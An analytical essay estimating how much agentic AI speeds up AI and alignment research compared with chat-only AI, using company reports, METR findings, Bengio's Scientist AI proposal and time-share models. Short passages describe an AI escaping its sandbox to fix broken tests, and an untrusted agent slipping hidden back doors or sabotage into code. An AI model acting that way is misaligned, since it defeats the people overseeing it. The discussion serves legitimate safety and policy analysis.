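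## What AI companies measure and what their staff report

OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of how their own researchers use agents, and both published some of these records in 2026. Their staff do machine-learning research every day and probably use agents more heavily than anyone else. But the companies mostly compare newer agents with older ones, or AI with no AI, rather than agents with question-answering AI. They also sell the products they are measuring.

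### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has described its researchers' use of coding agents in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (later that autumn). In the second, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

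The rates differ a lot by type of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and training environments come from ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Work | Agents' estimated success alone | What a chat assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Read the logs if someone passes them on |
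| Answering technical questions | 72% | Most of it |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Write the commands |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | Write the code, but not run it |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | Write the code, but not run it |

Agents did best on work that is close to answering questions. The broader categories show much the same pattern, with agents scoring 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Researchers restricted to chat would keep some help with the tasks that agents do most reliably, but they could lose a lot on the others, because a failed attempt at a hard coding task can save more time than a correct answer to an easy question.

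OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths. Its estimates describe the work researchers gave to agents, whereas METR bases its time horizon on a set of tasks that people have been timed on. Success is hard to judge because, as TechRadar notes, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. Such work would count as a success if judged when the agent stops, but might not if judged a week later.

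OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and 80% were writing serving code, the table's rates would give an overall success rate of 36%. If monitoring rose to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 57%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either task. The bias could also understate improvement, since people tend to try harder tasks once the easy ones work.

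Completion rates also don't translate directly into time saved. A researcher might spend half an hour instructing an agent and checking its work on a task that would take her three hours alone. If a failed attempt is worthless and she has to do the whole task herself, a 46% success rate means she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4. If a failed attempt leaves her with only half of the work to do, the average is 1.3 hours and the uplift is 2.3.

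| Illustrative task | Success alone | Uplift if failures are worthless | Uplift if failures do half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours, March | 23% | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Three hours, October | 46% | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| Six hours, March | 13% | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Six hours, October | 35% | 1.22 | 2.03 |

The six-hour rows assume an hour of instructing and checking. In this example, the uplift depends more on what a failed attempt leaves behind than on all the improvement since March. These uplifts compare working with agents to working without AI, so the agents' lead over chat would be smaller if chat saves time on the same tasks.

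### Eleven times as much agent time

Agents at OpenAI went from working 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher per day to 5.7, according to ixbt.com. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work. The figure had reached 3.1 by mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

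Agent time is an input to research, like computing power, so it doesn't measure how much research gets done. Sixteen agents may be trying 16 versions of the same idea, and 15 of those versions may be useless. Spending is slightly better evidence of value. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. But these figures are based on list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, and the researchers aren't spending their own money.

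Some of OpenAI's measures are closer to output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI said computing power had also become more available. Code per contributor has risen several-fold since before 2025, but OpenAI cautions that more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Researchers also ask colleagues for help with bugs less often, and one team has closed its support sessions. Chat assistants might have had some of that effect too.

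OpenAI's models have improved only a little faster than the industry trend. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for frontier models since late 2024. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of agents, because the two periods overlap and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected many finished models.

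For alignment research, OpenAI reports how much time its staff worked rather than how much they produced. The time they documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, as the company hired new staff and reassigned others. If the number of alignment experiments also rose by 77%, output per person would not have changed.

OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Researchers in safety and in post-training, which shapes how a trained model behaves, said people had come up with all of them and the models had helped carry them out. Some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex. If the safety researchers are right, giving up agents would mostly mean losing help with implementation.

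### What researchers would give up to keep agents

OpenAI's trade-off survey comes closer than any of its usage figures to measuring what researchers would lose without agents. The company asked 101 people in its research organization what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

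The answer about headcount implies that six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, or 10 / 6 = 1.67 times as much per person. The team doesn't necessarily produce 1.67 times as much research, because research also requires computing power, which agents don't add.

The two answers together give a rough estimate of the effect on output. Suppose a team's output is proportional to Nᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where N is the number of people, C is its computing power, and a is between 0 and 1. Doubling both N and C then doubles output. If agents make up exactly for losing 40% of the people, and also for losing 30% of the computing power, then:

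(1 / 0.6)ᵃ = (1 / 0.7)¹⁻ᵃ

This gives a = 0.41, and each side equals 1.23. The team would produce about 23% more research with agents, even though each person did the work of 1.67 people. The calculation treats the two medians as the answers of one typical respondent, and the formula is one of many that could fit.

Respondents' answers about what they would trade for agents are still opinions, since nobody had to give anything up. They may also have considered more than output. Someone who likes her colleagues may refuse to give up four of them even if agents would do more for the project, while others may offer to give up more than agents add because agents make their work less tiring. Respondents may also misjudge how much agents help, as developers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster with AI when they were actually slower.

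The three-month limit also affects the answers. A team that suddenly lost its agents would spend some of that time relearning how to work without them, so the loss would look larger than under a lasting restriction. But over several years, the team would also miss every improvement in agents, most of which would come after the first three months.

The meaning of the 1.67 also depends on what AI respondents thought they would still have. OpenAI's summary of the question mentions only "frontier coding agents", so some people may have imagined keeping chat or an older agent, and others having no AI. If the median respondent assumed she would keep chat with an equally good model, agents' lead over chat, measured in people, is 1.67. If she imagined having no AI, and chat would have made her 1.2 times as productive, the lead is 1.67 / 1.2 = 1.39. If she expected to keep an older agent, the lead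 over chat is more than 1.67, as long as the older agent beats chat.

### Anthropic's shares of code and research

Anthropic's best-known figures measure how much of its work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company said Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

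The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much more gets done. If people at Anthropic write as much code as they used to, and Claude's 80% is all extra, the company produces five times as much code. If the total hasn't changed, Claude has only replaced four-fifths of what people used to write. Part of such a share could also come from chat, because people can paste in code that a chat assistant wrote. The total amount of code is more informative. Kwa, who works at METR, has used Anthropic's figures for that total to estimate the uplift in research, though some of his colleagues disagree with the result.

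### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, checked some of Anthropic's evidence in an 11-week investigation and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR examined scores for released and unreleased models, computing budgets, surveys, code output and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

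METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given all the evidence, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Zvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

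The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Some of this uncertainty comes from the index itself, because nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 points takes as much research as going from 130 to 140. If later points are easier to gain, progress on the index can speed up even if research doesn't.

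METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI would then have made progress 2.0 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast. For the lower estimate, a pace 1.4 times the original, the same calculation gives 1.3.

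The figures of 1.3 and 1.7 partly compare agents with chat, because chat assistants were already common in the earlier period. Coding agents had also appeared before that period ended, so the figures estimate what AI has added beyond the help Anthropic already had. They may overstate the gain from agents, since much of it could come from better models, which researchers could also use through chat. But they may also understate it, because agents had probably begun to help before October 2025, and the comparison counts that help as part of the baseline.

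METR gave two reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Progress may have sped up only on tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. The first possibility matters more for alignment research, much of which has no automatic score.

METR's staff did not all agree on the result, but according to Zvi they had not expected much acceleration when they began, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models.

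### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might limit further acceleration. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. It acknowledges that much of the redacted material has more than one plausible interpretation, so other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

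Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the speedup would be "commercially sensitive" and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That concern is reasonable, but the same details would help show how much of the gain came from agents. For example, restricting researchers to chat would remove most of the gain if it came mainly from agents running experiments overnight, but researchers could keep most of it if it came mainly from better explanations of strange results.

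Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 was more cautious than the private version. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public report understated the acceleration.

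The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires further precautions once AI speeds up research past certain thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

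### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than these. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier had reported half that multiple.

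A few enthusiasts can raise an average like this. In an earlier Anthropic system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. One high answer can produce such a gap. For example, answers of 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8 have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.1. A critic whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong suspected that the reported uplifts were inflated.

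The answers to OpenAI's trade-off question suggest a much smaller gain. Someone who is 12 times as productive with agents should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues, or 92% of the headcount, to keep the agents. OpenAI's median respondent was willing to give up 40%, which implies being 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as productive with agents. The two groups work for different companies and may have compared agents with different alternatives. But if chat accounted for the whole difference, it would have to make people 12 / 1.67 = 7.2 times as productive, which is hard to believe.

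Part of the difference may arise because Anthropic's staff count experiments they would not have run without agents. Including these experiments raises uplift on new tasks more than uplift in value. Limited computing power could also explain why a large gain in people's productivity leads to a much smaller gain in the models.

### How METR uses surveys and criticizes them

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in its May survey of 349 technical workers. It asked them one question about how much faster AI tools made them around March 2026, and three about how much more valuable their work was. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents expected the gain to grow.

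METR considers surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. They are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study any other way, but people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. To estimate how valuable their work would have been without AI, respondents have to imagine several months that didn't happen, including the projects they would have chosen.

METR was more critical of an internal survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence supported it.

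Small surveys leave a lot of uncertainty. If all 15 respondents to a survey say no, up to 18% of the staff they represent could still say yes, at the 95% confidence level. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. A model that can't replace any researcher may still double how much each one gets done.

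### What self-reports can still be used for

Staff reports are more useful for tracking changes than for measuring the size of a gain. If people always overestimate their productivity by the same factor, a reported rise from 6 to 12 still means that productivity doubled. But that factor could change as people take on more work that is only practical with AI. It would help to ask the same people the same question each time, and to add one about a fixed task, such as how long it takes to fine-tune a model and plot the results.

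Staff can also describe which kinds of work AI has changed, information that success rates don't provide. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. They said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Asking staff a similar question about chat would show how much of the remaining work already benefits from question answering.

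OpenAI could adapt its trade-off survey to compare agents with chat. It could ask a random half of its researchers what share of headcount they would give up to keep agents rather than have no AI, and ask the other half what share they would give up to keep agents rather than have only chat with the same model. If the median answers were 50% and 40%, agents would be worth a factor of 1 / 0.5 = 2.0 compared with no AI and 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 compared with chat. Chat would then be worth a factor of 2.0 / 1.67 = 1.2 compared with no AI.

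A company could also actually offer teams extra computing power for a month if they used only chat. If half the teams accepted 20% more but almost none accepted 10% more, those choices would be better evidence of how much teams value agents than answers to a hypothetical question. The company could then draw lots among the teams that accepted, restrict only the winners to chat, and compare the two groups' results. Teams that value agents most would probably refuse the offer, so the comparison would underestimate how much those teams would lose without agents.

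## Estimating what a non-agentic restriction would cost alignment research

Nobody has limited a group of alignment researchers to question-answering AI and measured how much less they get done. One can still estimate the loss roughly from how researchers divide their time and how much each kind of AI speeds up each part of their work. Some researchers want to do science with non-agentic AI, while their critics expect such AI to be outcompeted by agents, and much of their dispute is about how much the restriction would slow research.

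### Research with an AI that doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. Researchers start with data, form several theories that could explain them, run an experiment to tell the theories apart, and add the result to the data. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would give each theory a probability and suggest informative experiments, which people would then perform or simulate.

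Researchers can use information theory to rank the experiments by how much they expect to learn from each. Suppose two theories of why a model cheats on tests are equally likely, so settling the question takes one bit of information. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under either theory provides no information about which is right. If the chance is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, the experiment provides about 0.53 bits on average. An AI could estimate this for thousands of candidate experiments without running any.

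For safety research, the main attraction of Scientist AI is trust. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent helping to design a safe superintelligent system might propose code with a back door that people can't detect. But an ordinary chat assistant could also propose such code, and a researcher might paste it into her project. Taking the tools away from an existing model would therefore give only part of the protection that Scientist AI is meant to offer.

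In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. He rejected the view that people need agents to get AI's benefits, calling it a false choice, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the plan as a bet that growing AI capability can be used for explanation and prediction rather than open-ended agency.

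Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the central component, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, which should keep it from developing goals about the world.

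The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small. They specify what the processing of the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their proof also doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

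LawZero's design allows some action. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate, auditable code would handle searching and tool use, and a guardrail would withhold answers that seem too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests having the Predictor supervise an agent, for example when the agent proposes installing a software patch. How much research would be lost under these designs depends on how much the surrounding code is allowed to do.

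### Why tools might lose to agents

The best-known argument against relying on non-agentic AI is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern thinks agents would be more intelligent than such tools and would outcompete them economically.

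The economic argument is that people become the bottleneck. If human decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, a firm gains more by removing the person. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people contributed less as the programs improved, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

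One argument that agents will be more intelligent than question-answering AI is that a system learns more when it can choose what to look at next. Researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a trial of fixed size needs. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a question-answering AI, because it can choose to only answer questions.

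Gwern acknowledges that this last point depends on the agent having learned when acting doesn't help. That isn't guaranteed, since some models have scored lower as agents than when giving single answers.

Bengio and colleagues' proposal partly addresses the argument about intelligence. Their system would choose experiments by calculating how informative they are, which doesn't require an agent trained to seek rewards in the world. They also note that developers could use reinforcement learning to tune training settings, because the effects would stay inside the computer. The same is true of many of Gwern's examples, such as choosing training data or deciding how long to compute, so a restriction could allow them.

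The reply is less helpful for alignment research, because most experiments in that field also run on a computer. Training a small model to resist jailbreaks changes little outside the machine, but an AI has to run commands to do it. A rule against acting in a loop would forbid this work, even though a rule against affecting the outside world could allow it.

Gwern also doubts that tools are safe, since people stop checking answers once they trust the system. The guardrail in LawZero's design would check answers automatically, but it relies on the Predictor being honest.

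Neither side expects developers to give up agents voluntarily. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more agentic anyway. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can stop developers from racing, and hope that a safer way to get AI's benefits would make coordination easier. An alignment team choosing its own tools can ask the narrower question of how much of its time goes to work that an agent would speed up.

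### Time shares and speed-ups

Gwern's trading example is a case of Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole process to the speed of its parts. For a research project, it gives:

uplift = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃)

Each p is the share of the project's time that one kind of work takes without AI, and each s is the factor by which AI speeds up that work.

Suppose a project would take 100 hours without AI: 50 for experiments, 20 for reading and writing, and 30 for judgment and discussion. If chat speeds these up by factors of 1.25, 1.25 and 1.1, the project takes 40 + 16 + 27.3 = 83.3 hours, an uplift of 1.20. If agents speed them up by 3, 1.5 and 1.1, it takes 16.7 + 13.3 + 27.3 = 57.3 hours, an uplift of 1.75.

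A team restricted to chat would then produce 1.20 / 1.75 = 69% as much as with agents, a loss of 31%. A program that takes 12 months with agents would take about 17.5 months with chat. The result depends heavily on the shares of time and the assumed speed-ups:

| Time on experiments / reading and writing / judgment | Agents' speed-up on experiments | Uplift with chat | Uplift with agents | Output lost |
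|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 3 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 31% |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | 3 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 16% |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 10 | 1.20 | 2.19 | 45% |

The second row might describe a team that does mostly theory or criticism, where question answering already provides much of the help. Even if agents completed experiments instantly, the loss in the first case would rise only to 51%, because agents speed up judgment no more than chat does. Gwern's bottleneck therefore also limits how much researchers can lose by giving up agents.

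The loss simplifies to the sum of w × (1 − 1/L) over the kinds of work, where w is the share of time each kind takes with chat and L is the agents' lead over chat on it. In the first case, experiments take 48% of the time with chat and the agents' lead is 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, so experiments contribute 28 of the 31 percentage points. Reading and writing contribute the other 3.

A team that already uses agents could easily get the shares wrong by taking them from its current timesheets. In the first case, experiments take only 29% of the time with agents, because agents have made them so quick. Treating the current shares as the shares without AI would give an estimated loss of 20% instead of 31%.

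### How much research eight times as much code implies

The formula also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But researchers may run more experiments when they become easier to run, and use the results in place of some discussion or theory. If so, they gain more from agents than the formula predicts, and would lose more by giving them up.

An argument Kwa published in July 2026 tests this assumption. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implies. He assumed that researchers originally spent half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

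In the simplest version, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Kwa also considered other degrees of substitution between code and other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, like a left shoe without a right one. The higher σ is, the more easily code can replace other work. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the uplift in research U and the increase in code M are:

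U = (0.5 × s^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)

At σ = 1 the first equation becomes the square root of s. Setting M to 8 gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers write eight times as much code only when coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it can, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

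The time-share formula assumes σ = 0. In that case, making coding instantaneous would free half of researchers' time, which would at most double their other work and the code needed to match it. Researchers therefore couldn't even have doubled their code without wasting some of it, so if Anthropic's extra code is as useful as the old code, the formula's assumption is wrong. With σ = 1, the loss in the first worked case rises from 31% to 38%.

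The extra code is probably less useful, however. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by that ratio reduces the uplift from 2.83 to 2.1. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, thinks AI could make code 1.5 times as long, and that about half of what remains after correcting for length could have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

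Researchers may also write more code because agents have made it enjoyable, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well. Kwa thinks a central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but Rush gives these problems more weight and would not conclude so much from a single measure.

Kwa's calculation also doesn't directly compare agents with chat. The early years of Anthropic's data include some use of chat, and the models have improved since. If today's models would give an uplift of 1.2 through chat, output with agents would be about 2.4 times output with chat by Kwa's simplest calculation, and 1.4 times after Rush's discounts. A restriction would reduce output by 58% in the first case and 27% in the second.

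### Agents that work while nobody watches

The time-share formula counts only the researcher's own hours. If an agent tests ideas overnight that she might never have tested herself, the formula leaves out that work.

On the NanoGPT speedrun, an unattended agent added roughly 20% to 40% of what one person would achieve alone in a week, counting only improvements the maintainer would accept. Adding that to the uplift of 1.75 in the first worked case gives 1.95 to 2.15, and raises the loss from 31% to between 38% and 44%. That range is probably too high for alignment research, because much of it has no score as clear as the speedrun's.

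Computing power limits this extra work. Suppose a team has eight GPUs and each experiment uses one of them for 10 hours, so the GPUs can complete about 134 experiments a week. A researcher who has 20 hours a week to prepare experiments can prepare 40 if each takes her 30 minutes with chat. If an agent reduces this to five minutes, she could prepare 240, but the GPUs can run only 134. The agent therefore lets her run 3.4 times as many experiments instead of six times as many.

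With only two GPUs, the team could run about 34 experiments a week. A researcher using chat could keep both GPUs busy by queuing runs for nights and weekends. An agent would not let her run more experiments, but it would free about 14 hours of her week for other work. It could also make better use of the GPUs by stopping bad runs early, or worse use of them by testing many small variations.

Scarce computing power also reduces how much research slows when people become less productive. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a 31% loss in labor productivity slows research by 19%, and a 45% loss slows it by 28%. These exponents are estimates for AI development as a whole, and a team that mostly writes proofs would depend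 much more on labor.

### Replacing the assumed speed-ups

Studies have measured few of the numbers in the worked cases. The assumed speed-up from chat on experiments is 1.25. Trials found similar speed-ups for Copilot (1.26) and Google's editor features (1.27), but those were mainly autocomplete tools. For reading and writing, the closest measurement comes from the trial in which consultants with GPT-4 took 25% less time, a speed-up of 1.33. Nobody has measured how much chat or agents speed up judgment about alignment research, so those speed-ups are assumptions, as are the time shares.

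There is more evidence on agents' lead over chat in coding, which can stand in for their lead on experiments. The table uses the time shares from the worked cases and assumes no lead on reading, writing or judgment:

| Evidence for the agents' lead | Lead | Loss with 50% experiments | Loss with 20% experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study, elapsed time | 0.9 | −5% | −2% |
| 718 firms, pull requests | 1.2 | 8% | 3% |
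| GitHub developers, pull requests | 1.5 to 1.7 | 16% to 20% | 6% to 8% |
| Copilot study, active time | 2.0 | 24% | 9% |
| Copilot study, correct solutions per active hour | 4.8 | 38% | 15% |

Chen and colleagues measured the two Copilot leads for time directly, while the lead of 4.8 also relies on an assumption about failed attempts. Where the loss is negative, the restriction would slightly raise output, but only if researchers had nothing to do while the agent ran.

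The leads from firms and GitHub come from measured changes in output, so treating them as speed-ups assumes developers spent as much time coding as before.

For a team that spends half its time on experiments, the most relevant estimate is the 24% loss based on active time. At that rate, a 12-month program would take nearly 16 months. The 31% loss in the first worked case is on the high side of this evidence because it assumes a lead of 2.4, slightly above any direct measurement of speed. OpenAI's trade-off survey implies a 40% loss of output per person if respondents expected to keep chat, but that figure reflects their opinions about giving up agents for three months.

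A restriction could also slow research more if it required a different kind of model. All of these estimates assume that researchers can use the same model through chat, but Scientist AI would need its own training method, and nobody knows whether it would write code as well as commercial models. In METR's pilot, a better model made people 1.8 times as fast on one task, so using a weaker one could slow researchers as much as giving up the agent's tools.

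However, agents' work may take longer to check. In the first worked case, agents save 26 hours on a project that takes 57 hours with their help. If looking for hidden errors or sabotage added 26 hours that a chat user wouldn't need, agents would save no time. Bengio and colleagues' worry about back doors is therefore relevant to how much a restriction would slow research, as well as to its safety benefit.

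### Partial restrictions

A restriction doesn't have to remove all of the help that agents provide. In the first worked case, researchers would lose only 10% of their output if they could still do experiments 2.2 times as fast as without AI and kept the agents' help with reading and writing. Several arrangements might get close to this:

| Arrangement | What it could recover | What researchers would still lose | Main thing untested |
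|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, with an assistant who runs the code | Much of the researcher's own time | Fast rounds, cheap labor and overnight work | How long it takes to brief and check the assistant |
| Fixed pipeline | Repeated attempts at tasks with a reliable score | Flexible debugging and exploration | How well it works for alignment with current models |
| Sandboxed agent with short runs | Setup, debugging and small experiments | Long unattended searches | How short runs can be before output falls |

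The first arrangement is closest to Bengio and colleagues' original cycle, in which people run the experiments. The first worked project takes 23 more hours of experimental work with chat than with agents. An assistant could do those 23 hours, leaving the researcher with 60 hours of work, so one assistant could support two or three researchers.

Having an assistant do some of the work would save the researcher's time without reducing the total amount of work. If the assistant earned half as much as the researcher, the project would cost as much as 72 hours of her time, compared with 57 with an agent. The loss in output per dollar of wages would fall from 31% to 20%, excluding fees for the AI. Explaining the work to the assistant would reduce the saving, and the assistant couldn't restart failed runs all night as an agent could.

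A fixed pipeline would recover more of the lost research where software can score the results. It might prompt a model for 40 ways to reduce sycophancy, train a small model with each, and give the researcher the scores. Agentless did something similar with software patches in 2024, but newer models seem to gain more from choosing their own actions.

How much the restriction reduces research output depends largely on whether the pipeline returns the scores to the model for another attempt. A user can turn a question-answering system into an agent by doing this repeatedly, so a strict restriction would allow the 40 proposals but not a second round based on their results. That could lead to much worse results from models that learn well from detailed feedback, as DeepSeek-R1 did on GPU kernels.

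A pipeline with feedback would still be easier to audit than an agent, because people would write the list of permitted steps beforehand. It would help least when an experiment fails for a reason nobody anticipated. For example, the agents in the open-ended case studies had to repair GPU machines that kept crashing, and a program with a fixed list of steps might stop in that situation.

A sandboxed agent would probably recover the most. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting an AI's actions and planning horizon as ways to reduce the risk from agents. For instance, an agent could work on a copy of the code without internet access and stop after an hour. Fixing the bug in the earlier example takes 15 one-minute rounds, well within this limit, so the researcher would still save all 45 active minutes.

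The restriction would hinder long searches more. A 12-hour search divided into one-hour runs would need 11 restarts. If someone took five minutes to read the results and approve each restart, that would add a tolerable 55 minutes of active time. But the search would also stop whenever nobody was there to approve the next run, so a job that could finish overnight might take a day and a half of working time.

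The time limit makes long-term planning harder only if the agent also loses its memory when a run ends. If each run automatically passes its notes and unfinished plan to the next, twelve one-hour runs may differ little from one 12-hour run. Starting afresh each time would be safer, but the agent would have to reread the code and might repeat its mistakes. A person could read and edit the notes between runs, but might stop doing so carefully after the first few runs.

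Sandboxes can also fail. The If Anyone Builds It page cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A short run gives an agent less time to do damage after an escape, but it doesn't prevent the escape.

Combining an agent with LawZero's guardrail might make longer runs acceptable, as long as the guardrail rarely blocked harmless actions. If it mistakenly blocked 1% of actions and the errors were independent, an agent that takes 80 actions per session would be interrupted at least once in 55% of sessions. At an error rate of 0.1%, this would happen in 8% of sessions. A researcher whose agent is interrupted in most sessions can't rely on it to work overnight, so the guardrail's error rate would largely determine how much unattended work she recovers.
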